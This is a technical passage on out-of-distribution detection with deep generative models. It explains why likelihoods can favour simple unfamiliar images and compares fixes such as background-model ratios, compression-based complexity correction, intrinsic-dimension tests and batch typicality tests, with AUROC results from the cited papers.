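With 1% replacement and no penalty, the background model learned nearly everything the main model had. A moderate penalty fixed this almost regardless of the replacement rate, which suggests that random replacement is just one way to limit what the background model learns. The local-pixel ratio has the same limitation, because the local model becomes the full model when the neighbourhood is large enough.

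The bottom right corner of the table shows the opposite fault, where heavy damage combined with a heavy penalty left the background model too weak to learn informative patterns and the AUROC fell to 0.706. The weakest possible background model gives every input the same density, so dividing by it ranks inputs exactly as the raw likelihood does. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the raw likelihood would be the best score if unfamiliar inputs were spread uniformly over the whole space, but real ones seldom are.

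A background model can also be too strong. Schirrmeister and colleagues divided the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 Glow by that of a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images, and the AUROC for SVHN was 0.166, against 0.939 when the denominator was also a Glow. PixelCNN++ is the better density model, and its advantage over Glow is much larger on photographs than on house numbers, so dividing by its likelihood penalised the familiar CIFAR-10 images most. When the two model types were swapped, the AUROC was still 0.948, so in this case the mismatch did harm only when the stronger model was the denominator.

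Likelihood regret fails in a similar way if too much of the model is refitted. When Xiao and colleagues let the optimiser change the decoder as well as the encoder, the AUROC for SVHN dropped from 0.875 to 0.195. A whole network can adapt to any single image, familiar or not, so the improvement no longer indicates novelty.

The ratio still fails when the input is unfamiliar to the background model too. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages and used the ratio to detect spam. Compared with the raw likelihood, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991 on a collection of company emails, but lowered it from 0.960 to 0.866 on text messages, and from 0.957 to 0.810 with a larger model. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Both the pretrained and the finetuned model give such text a low likelihood, so the division cancels the evidence that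 the message is unusual. Finetuning the pretrained model on spam before taking the ratio brought the AUROC to 1.000, but that requires a collection of the messages one is trying to detect.

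## Correcting for how simple an input is

A background model usually requires training a second network. If unfamiliar images get high likelihoods because they are simple, an alternative is to estimate how simple each image is and adjust its score accordingly. An ordinary image compressor can provide this estimate without any training.

### Variance and curvature

An early mathematical account explained the effect in terms of variance. A standard Gaussian model of a single number x has a log-density equal to a constant minus x²/2. For numbers with mean 0 and variance v, the average log-density is therefore that constant minus v/2. Numbers with variance 0.5 score higher on average than numbers with variance 1, even though the model describes the second group perfectly.

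Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning to images. Near a point x₀, a smooth log-density is approximately quadratic:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient at x₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Now average this over an unfamiliar source Q, average it over the familiar source P, and subtract. The first term cancels. If both sources have mean x₀, the gradient term averages to zero as well, which leaves

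E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

where Σ is a source's covariance matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Where the log-density curves downward, as it does around a peak, the source with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood.

To apply the formula to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they used the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, so that only the Gaussian part contributes curvature. They also treated the pixel values as uncorrelated. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the variances summed over all pixel positions are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's three colour channels, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's. The predicted gap is

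E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the model's Gaussian and the α's depend on the weights it has learned. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. That would explain why averaging five Glows barely changed the gap, and why the gap stayed fairly constant during training.

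Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude. The average pixel values of the two collections differ by up to 38 brightness levels, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the result does not cover the standard Glow, whose volume term varies. The approximation's qualitative predictions were still correct. Of the colour collections compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, which fits the order of their likelihoods under the Glow trained on ImageNet. When Nalisnick and colleagues greyed CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving every pixel value toward 128, which shrinks the variance, the likelihoods of both collections rose.

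### Variance or complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, argued that the complexity of the input is the important property. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and used it to score twelve image datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by greyscale characters, digits and clothes on black backgrounds. Traffic signs, varied photographs and random noise had the lowest.

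They then varied complexity directly. They started with random noise and replaced the pixels in each square block with their average, using blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. At 32, the whole image is one colour. The log-likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

This experiment changes complexity and variance together, because averaging k² independent values also divides their variance by k². Their single-colour images separate the two. Each has a colour drawn at random from the full range, which gives every pixel value a variance of 1/12 across the collection. Summed over 1,024 pixel positions, the variance is about 85 per channel, more than in any channel of CIFAR-10. The variance formula would therefore predict a lower likelihood for these images than for photographs, yet they had the highest likelihood of all. The formula fails here because it treats pixels as uncorrelated, while all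 the pixels in a single-colour image have the same colour.

In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) examined how the effect arises inside a flow. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding noise, and passed them through five flow architectures. In all five, simpler images landed closer to the centre of the latent distribution, where its density is highest. In the three architectures with a variable volume term, that term rose too. They suggest that close variants of a simple image differ very little in their pixels, so the flow must either stretch the space around such images, which raises the volume term, or place them in a dense region. Part of this argument rests on experiments rather than proof.

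The theoretical measure of an input's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute this in general, but the input's losslessly compressed size gives an upper limit. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues found correlations of −0.90 to −0.96 between compressed size and log-likelihood. Using compressed size alone as the novelty score gave an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 from using likelihood.

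The two measures disagreed on other images, though, and a correction can use that disagreement. Traffic signs tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, so compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.356 on them. Glow tended to use more bits for the signs than for the photographs, and its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.609.

### Subtracting the compressed size

The score of Serrà and colleagues takes four steps.

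1. Train a density model on the familiar data.
2. Compress the new input with a lossless format such as PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF, and count the bits, leaving out the file header.
3. Divide by the number of values in the input, which gives the compressed size L(x) in bits per dimension.
4. Subtract L(x) from the density model's own bits per dimension. Higher results indicate less familiar inputs.

In symbols, with D for the number of values,

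S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

This is another likelihood ratio. A lossless compressor that stores an input in b bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, just as a density model implies a compression scheme. If p₀ is the compressor's implied distribution, then L(x) = −log₂ p₀(x) / D, and

S(x) = [log₂ p₀(x) − log₂ p(x)] / D

The compressor thus replaces the learned background model. Serrà and colleagues call it a universal model because its designers did not adapt it to any particular kind of image. A familiar image should need fewer bits under the trained model than under the compressor. An unfamiliar simple image needs few bits under both, so its high density no longer counts as evidence that it is familiar. An unfamiliar complex image needs many bits under both, but should need more under the trained model.

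In the example below, the first column of numbers gives Nalisnick and colleagues' averages for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The compressed sizes are invented, although no lossless compressor can average fewer than 8 bits per dimension on random noise.

| Image | Glow, bits per dimension | Compressed size, bits per dimension | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.46 | 4.40 | −0.94 |
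| SVHN house number | 2.39 | 2.60 | −0.21 |
| Single colour | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Random noise | 15.77 | 8.00 | 7.77 |

The photograph ranks as more novel than the house number and the single colour under the raw likelihood, but as the most familiar of the four under S.

Serrà and colleagues suggest flagging every input with S above zero, meaning that the compressor did better than the trained model. This rule would miss the house number in the example. A neural network that has learned how neighbouring pixels behave may well do better than a general compressor on unfamiliar pictures too. They also suggest setting the threshold at a chosen quantile of the scores of familiar images, which avoids the problem and needs no unfamiliar examples.

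### Gains and weak cases

The table gives Serrà and colleagues' AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Tested on | Glow, raw | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
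| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

On MNIST, FashionMNIST and the single-colour images, the AUROC rose from below 0.03 to 1.000 with both models. The gains were much smaller on photographs like those in CIFAR-10, and the correction made TinyImageNet harder to detect with PixelCNN++. Serrà and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, so a low AUROC on them is partly reasonable.

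The last row shows a flaw in the comparison. The in-distribution scores came from the images the models had trained on, and all the other images were new to them. CIFAR-10 test images are in-distribution and should score 0.5, but with Glow they scored 0.618. Glow fits its training images slightly better than new ones, and removing the variation due to complexity probably makes that difference easier to see. The figure of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore overstates how well the method separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 scored only 0.021 above the CIFAR-10 test images.

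Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free, but the user must still choose a compressor. With Glow, this choice made a large difference on some pairs.

| Trained on | Tested on | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

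No compressor was best in every test, and choosing one from such results requires unfamiliar examples to test on. Using the smallest of several compressed sizes for each image made no clear difference, because FLIF almost always produced the smallest.

They also report that larger density models tend to detect novel inputs better. For three increasing sizes of Glow, they list AUROCs on SVHN of 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950, all labelled as PNG results. But 0.950 matches the figure they give elsewhere for FLIF, and the same model reached 0.787 with PNG. Most of the apparent gain from the largest model therefore seems to come from switching the compressor from PNG to FLIF.

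### What remains after the subtraction

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation of why ratios of this kind work. Of the two parts of the average cost of images, entropy and misfit, the entropy is the same for the density model p and the compressor's distribution p₀, so it disappears from the average ratio:

E_Q[log p₀(x) − log p(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(Q ‖ p₀)

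The same holds for learned background models. For the unfamiliar source Q to score higher on average than the familiar source P, the requirement is then

KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) > KL(Q ‖ p₀) − KL(P ‖ p₀)

The left side measures how much worse the density model fits the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones, and the right side measures the same for the compressor. The subtraction removes the entropy but introduces the compressor's own inefficiency.

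When unfamiliar images have a higher log-likelihood on average, they also have a higher one in most individual comparisons if the average gap is large relative to its spread. Suppose the log-likelihood of a random unfamiliar image minus that of a random familiar one has mean μ > 0 and standard deviation s. By Chebyshev's inequality, the raw likelihood puts at least 1 − s²/μ² of pairs in the wrong order. Nalisnick and colleagues' averages give a μ of about 3,300 bits when house numbers are the unfamiliar images and photographs the familiar ones. If s were 1,000 bits, a figure invented for illustration, at least about 91% of pairs would be in the wrong order.

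Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they do not establish how much of the gap entropy explains. They also concede that entropy cannot fully explain the gap if the two sources never overlap, because a perfect model of photographs would then give house numbers zero density, however low their entropy. Real models give them nonzero density, which suggests that poor fit also contributes.

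The inequality also indicates which inputs subtraction will hurt. A compressor can waste only a few bits on a plain image, but it may waste many on a detailed photograph whose regularities it cannot exploit. If the familiar images are detailed and the unfamiliar ones plain, the right side is negative and subtraction helps. When the reverse is true, the right side is positive and may outweigh the left.

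Serrà and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, the more complex dataset in each usual pair. Three later papers reversed the pairs by training on the simpler dataset, a setting in which the raw likelihood already does well. These are *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. Each table cell gives the AUROC before and after the complexity correction.

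| Work | Density model | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 | Trained on MNIST, tested on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamkari and colleagues | Normalizing flow | 0.987 → 0.771 | 1.000 → 0.945 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | VAE | 0.999 → 0.993 | 0.999 → 0.990 |
| *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* | ResFlow, a newer flow | 0.997 → 0.991 | 0.979 → 0.341 |

The correction lowered the AUROC every time, but by very different amounts. Osada and colleagues got a much worse result with Glow and JPEG2000. When Glow was trained on SVHN, their corrected score had an AUROC of only 0.081 on CIFAR-10 and no more than 0.216 on any other photograph dataset. It still detected pure noise perfectly, because noise has no regularities that a compressor could fail to exploit, while the density model fits it extremely badly.

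Images about as complex as the training data are also a problem for the score. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Osada and colleagues measured 0.941 on SVHN, but only 0.528 on CelebA and 0.360 on TinyImageNet. Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.701 on CelebA and 0.875 on TinyImageNet with the same type of model and the same compressor. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, so neither set of figures is a reliable guide to how well the score would work on a new collection of photographs.

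### Penalising complexity in both directions

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to how subtraction treats complex images. Subtracting L(x) lowers each image's novelty score by its compressed size, so it lowers the score of an unfamiliar image that is more complex than the training data by more than it lowers the scores of familiar images. They propose subtracting less once an image's complexity exceeds the average for familiar images.

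They measure complexity with the singular value decomposition, which breaks an image into layers of decreasing importance. The number of layers needed to rebuild an image to a fixed accuracy, n, serves as its complexity. If n₀ is the reference number for familiar images, the credit is

C(x) = n / n₀ if n < n₀, and 2 − n / n₀ otherwise

Suppose n₀ is 16. An image that needs 8 layers gets a credit of 0.5, and one that needs 16 gets the maximum of 1. An image that needs 24 would get 1.5 without the penalty, but gets 0.5 with it. The method multiplies the credit by a constant to match the scale of the log-likelihood, then adds the two.

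The full method, Resultant, makes a second change that applies only to models with hidden codes. Li, Wang and colleagues train a small extra network on the codes the VAE assigns to familiar images, then replace the standard Gaussian in the VAE's bound with the distribution this network learns. The table shows AUROCs for their VAE.

| Trained on | Tested on | Raw | PNG subtraction | Penalised credit alone | Resultant |
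|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.990 | 0.341 | 0.992 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.759 | 0.733 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.507 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The penalised credit avoided the loss on the reversed pair, but on its own it failed to detect MNIST digits, which plain PNG subtraction detected almost perfectly. The new code distribution accounted for most of the detection there, with an AUROC of 0.897 by itself. Li, Wang and colleagues intend the credit to be at least as high, on average, for familiar images as for unfamiliar ones. The formula does not guarantee this, because unfamiliar images that all needed exactly n₀ layers would get the maximum credit, while familiar images vary around n₀ and so average less. On traffic signs, Resultant reached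 only 0.530 with the CIFAR-10 model.

Osada and colleagues dropped the subtraction. They computed each training image's compressed size and the log-density of its latent point, then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to these pairs. A new image is suspect if its pair is improbable under the mixture, which can happen if the image is too simple, too complex or unusual for its complexity. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this method scored 0.915 on SVHN, 0.832 on CelebA and 0.886 on TinyImageNet, which is slightly worse than subtraction on the house numbers in SVHN but much better on the photographs in the other two datasets.

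In the original test, the joint score had an AUROC of 0.999 on CelebA with ResFlow and JPEG2000. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* repeated the test with ResFlow but used PNG instead of JPEG2000, and the AUROC was 0.405. The joint score can evidently depend on the compressor or on training details as much as the subtraction does.

### Adding noise to raise the entropy

If low entropy gives unfamiliar inputs their high likelihood, another option is to raise the entropy by adding noise. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* derives a guarantee for this. Add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every value of the unfamiliar inputs, and leave the familiar ones alone. The average log-likelihood of the familiar inputs then exceeds that of the unfamiliar ones by at least

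(D/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ p)

This limit rises with σ. In a test with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise to only the SVHN images brought the AUROC close to 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01, or two to three brightness levels out of 256.

In practice, it is not known in advance which inputs to disturb, so the proposed method adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training set. A ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, turns each training image into a list of features, which the detector stores. For a new image, the detector finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the image's features and any stored list, adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), and computes the flow's log-likelihood for the noisy image.

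With ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.026 to 0.992, and the method stayed above 0.92 on all ten pairs, including the reversed ones. But the similarity λ alone, with no density model, scored 0.995 on SVHN and did at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten pairs. A variant that gave the flow the noise without the image reached 0.994, even though the flow could then measure only the amount of noise, which λ had already determined. These results support the claim that entropy strongly affects the likelihood, but most of the detection comes from the pretrained classifier.

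Another experiment replaced λ with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the combined score reached 0.816, so the flow added information. But the flow's raw likelihood alone has an AUROC of 0.997 on this pair, so combining it with a poor similarity measure made the detector much worse.

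### Counting directions instead of bits

Kamkari and colleagues measure how simple an image is by its *local intrinsic dimension*. Images from one source lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension at an image is the number of independent directions in which the image can change while staying on that surface. A circle drawn in a plane has dimension 1, although each of its points has two coordinates. Simple images can vary in fewer ways, so their dimension is lower.

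They use a small model in three dimensions to show how a low dimension allows high density. The model is a mixture of two distant Gaussian clusters. The familiar cluster is a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The unfamiliar cluster is a thin thread, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. It has a share δ of the probability, and the sheet has the rest. Apart from a common constant, the peak densities are

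sheet: (1 − δ) / (σ²ε)  thread: δ / (σε²)

With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the sheet's peak is 9,990 and the thread's is 100,000. The thread is ten times as dense, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it because it occupies so little volume. This is a geometric example of how a region can have high density but little probability mass, which also motivates tests based on the typical set.

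It also explains a result from Kamkari and colleagues, who found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples lower likelihoods than MNIST digits, even though it never generates digits. A mismatch between the model and its training data cannot explain this, because the samples come from the model itself.

The estimate of the dimension at an image comes from the trained model, not the image file. A flow turns a latent point into an image, and the singular values of its matrix of derivatives measure how far the image moves when the latent point moves in each direction. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cutoff. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the method adds slight noise to many copies of the image and records the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. These directions point back toward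 the surface on which the model's images lie, so the number of independent directions is the number of dimensions that do not belong to the surface.

No single cutoff worked well on every dataset. The cutoff was therefore set so that the estimates for training images match those of a standard method based on each image's nearest neighbours. Setting it this way requires only familiar data.

Their detector flags an input if its log-likelihood is below one threshold or its estimated dimension is below another. Unlike Bishop's rule, it also flags inputs with high density and low dimension. The table compares AUROCs for their flow.

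| Trained on | Tested on | Raw likelihood | Complexity correction | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

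The last column reports a best-case version of AUROC. A detector with two thresholds has many possible detection rates for each false-alarm rate, depending on how it divides the false alarms between the two tests. Kamkari and colleagues took the best detection rate at every false-alarm rate and computed the area under that curve. The result cannot fall below that of the raw likelihood, because setting the dimension threshold to zero turns the detector back into Bishop's rule. The matching figures in the last two rows therefore mean that the dimension test added nothing there. Finding the best thresholds also requires the unfamiliar images, so a user without them could still do worse than with the raw likelihood.

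A user who has only familiar data could set each of the two thresholds to flag 2.5% of familiar inputs, which keeps the combined false-alarm rate at or below 5%. On a model trained on house numbers, half of that 5% would go to a dimension test that doesn't help detect photographs.

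## Testing whether a batch of inputs is typical

The most probable single outcome can be one that almost never occurs. A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, illustrates this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular sequence of 80 heads and 20 tails is about a trillion times less probable, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ of them, so the chance of getting one is about 10%. In 99% of experiments, the coin lands heads between 69 and 90 times. A run of 100 heads would therefore be good evidence that someone had swapped the coin, even though it is the original coin's most probable sequence.

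The *typical set* makes this idea precise. Let H be the entropy of a distribution p, meaning the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. A batch of M inputs belongs to the typical set if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. The law of large numbers implies that a large enough batch of independent samples from p will almost certainly satisfy this. With M = 1, the formula defines typicality for a single input.

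### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. In a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. For a random sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared values, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so r² has mean 3,072 and standard deviation 78.4.

Halving these figures converts them to log-density. The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats above the average for samples (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits). The standard deviation among samples is 39.2 nats, so the centre is about 39 standard deviations above the average. Samples lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre, and nearly all fall between 53 and 58.

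Samples from a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian lie far from the origin because the volume of a thin shell grows faster with radius than the density falls. The shell's volume at radius r is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹. Moving from radius 27.7 to 55.4 lowers the log-density by 1,152 nats but raises the logarithm of the shell's volume by 2,129.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, imagine such a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though samples from the Gaussian never look like it. They suspected that deep generative models behave similarly, because their earlier FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, yet nobody saw it generate one.

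For single images, this remains an analogy. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) points out that the known concentration results cover only special classes of distribution, which do not describe natural images in general. A test on a batch has a firmer basis, because the law of large numbers applies to the average log-likelihood of independent images, even if the individual values vary widely.

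### The test step by step

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that works with any model whose likelihood one can compute or closely approximate.

1. Train a density model on familiar data, keeping some familiar inputs aside.
2. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training data. This is the entropy estimate, Ĥ.
3. Choose a batch size M. Draw many batches of that size from the held-out inputs, with replacement (a procedure called the bootstrap). For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and Ĥ.
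4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these differences, such as the 99th percentile.
5. For a new batch, compute the same absolute difference and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

The absolute value makes the test flag batches whose likelihoods are either too high or too low. All steps except the last happen before deployment, and none needs unfamiliar examples. The experiments used 50 bootstrap batches drawn from 5,000 held-out images, and drawing more made little difference. The 99th percentile of 50 values is close to the largest of them, so the false-alarm rate should be nearer 2% than 1%.

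The definition uses the model's own entropy, which can be estimated from samples the model generates. In the researchers' experiments, this usually worked less well than using the training data. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the version based on samples flagged no batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters, while the version based on training data flagged all of them. The likelihoods of the generated samples were too spread out. Strictly speaking, the better version tests whether a batch has the same average likelihood as the training data, not whether it belongs to the model's typical set. This is a sensible test whether or not the typical-set explanation is correct.

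The held-out inputs matter because models slightly overfit their training data. The 2018 Glow for CIFAR-10 needed about 240 more bits for an average test image than for an average training image. A threshold based on training images would make the test reject every sufficiently large batch of genuine photographs. A threshold based on held-out images allows for the gap, but it stays above roughly 240 bits. An unfamiliar source whose average is closer to Ĥ than this threshold would therefore pass at any batch size.

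### Results by batch size

The table shows the share of batches that the test flagged. The false-alarm column gives the range over the three batch sizes.

| Model and training data | Tested on | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 0–2% |
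| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% | 1% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% | 1–2% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% | 1–2% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% | 3–5% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3–5% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% | 3–4% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% | 3–4% |

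Unlike a one-sided threshold on the likelihood, the test works in both directions between house numbers and photographs.

Detection improves quickly with batch size because averaging M independent values divides their standard deviation by √M. Under the 2018 Glow model, the code lengths of house-number images are on average about 3,060 bits shorter than those of the training photographs. Suppose the code length of a single photograph has a standard deviation of 1,700 bits, an invented figure, and the threshold is 2.6 standard deviations of the batch average. For single images the threshold is then 4,420 bits, so the average house-number image would not be flagged. For pairs it is about 3,130 bits, and roughly half the pairs would exceed it. For batches of ten it is about 1,400 bits, less than half the 3,060-bit gap.

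An ordinary t-test on the average log-likelihoods did about as well, flagging 44% of the SVHN pairs. The benefit therefore comes mainly from averaging and from flagging averages that are too high as well as too low, and little comes from the bootstrap. A related test by Choi and Jang's group, which measures distance from the Gaussian shell in a flow's latent space, gave quite different results. When Nalisnick and colleagues ran a version of it with the CIFAR-10 Glow, it flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25, so what counts as typical depends on the coordinates used to measure it.

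Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, later measured how much a second input helps. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the typicality test's AUROC rose from 0.646 for single images to 0.768 for pairs. Results also depended on the optimiser used in training. On pairs of MNIST digits, a Glow trained on FashionMNIST scored 0.853 with Adam but 0.619 with RMSProp, although the two models fit FashionMNIST about equally well.

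### Sources with matching likelihoods

With PixelCNN, larger batches did not help the test detect NotMNIST letters. The model's likelihoods for letters and clothes overlap almost completely, and the test flagged letters less often than clothes. With the VAE, the test detected the same letters almost every time from two images, so the failure depends on the model as well as the data.

Nalisnick and colleagues report two more failures. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and of both CIFAR datasets peaked at nearly the same value. The average for the CIFAR images was closer to Ĥ than the average for held-out faces, so any threshold low enough to flag the CIFAR images would have flagged the faces too.

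As the batch size M grows, the batch's average negative log-likelihood approaches the expected value for the images' source, which is the source's entropy plus the KL divergence from the source to the model. If this sum equals Ĥ, the test statistic goes to zero, so larger batches cannot help. An unfamiliar source can meet this condition if its entropy is low enough to offset the model's poor fit. House numbers are detectable because their entropy is so low that the sum falls below Ĥ, but a somewhat more complex source could match Ĥ exactly.

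Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, deliberately constructed images that differ from real photographs but have similar likelihoods. They trained a RealNVP flow on SVHN and generated images from it after multiplying the latent points by a temperature, which controls how varied the images are. Under a second RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, these images had negative log-likelihoods of 1.51 bits per dimension at temperature 0.7, 2.88 at 1.0 and 5.43 at 1.3, compared with 3.48 for real photographs. At temperature 1.1, the generated images had likelihoods around the photographs' median, so a test that flags unusually high or low likelihoods had a low AUROC, although the images look nothing like photographs.

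The same can happen with a perfect model. Bergamin and colleagues consider a familiar source that is a standard Gaussian and an unfamiliar source that produces the same values with their minus signs removed. The log-density depends only on the squares of the values, which do not change, so the test cannot distinguish the sources. Yet the probability that a genuine sample in 3,072 dimensions has no negative values is only 2⁻³⁰⁷².

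Wang and colleagues give a different example, a list made by repeating a pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2. With 3,072 values, the list's squared length is exactly 3,072, so it lies on the shell where genuine samples fall despite its obvious pattern. A check for correlations between values would easily detect the pattern. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) takes a similar approach, testing whether an input's latent point under a flow looks like Gaussian noise.

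These examples show that the information is often available but is lost when the likelihood is averaged. In Nalisnick and colleagues' comparison, a test based on the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels flagged every batch of ten NotMNIST letters, using the same PixelCNN with which the typicality test had failed to detect them. On MNIST, the gradient test flagged only 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

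### What a batch assumes and what it costs

The test treats a batch as independent inputs from a single source. If only part of the batch is unfamiliar, the familiar inputs make the difference smaller. In the invented example, the threshold for batches of 25 is 884 bits, so about eight images would have to be house numbers for the average to cross it.

A batch's average likelihood can also look typical because its inputs deviate in opposite directions and cancel out. With the 2018 Glow's averages, 25 images of house numbers and two of random noise together average 3.38 bits per dimension, against 3.386 for the training photographs. The batch would look typical even though it contains no familiar image. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could detect such a mixture because it compares the whole distribution of likelihoods instead of just the average. It also did better than the typicality test on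 CIFAR-10 batches of 25 under the ImageNet Glow, flagging 89% instead of 74%, but it flagged no batches of two.

Independence is a strong assumption for an agent, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. The average score of ten such frames varies almost as much as the score of one, so a threshold set using independently drawn images would be too tight and cause extra false alarms. Calibrating on batches of consecutive familiar frames would address this, but would remove much of the benefit of averaging.

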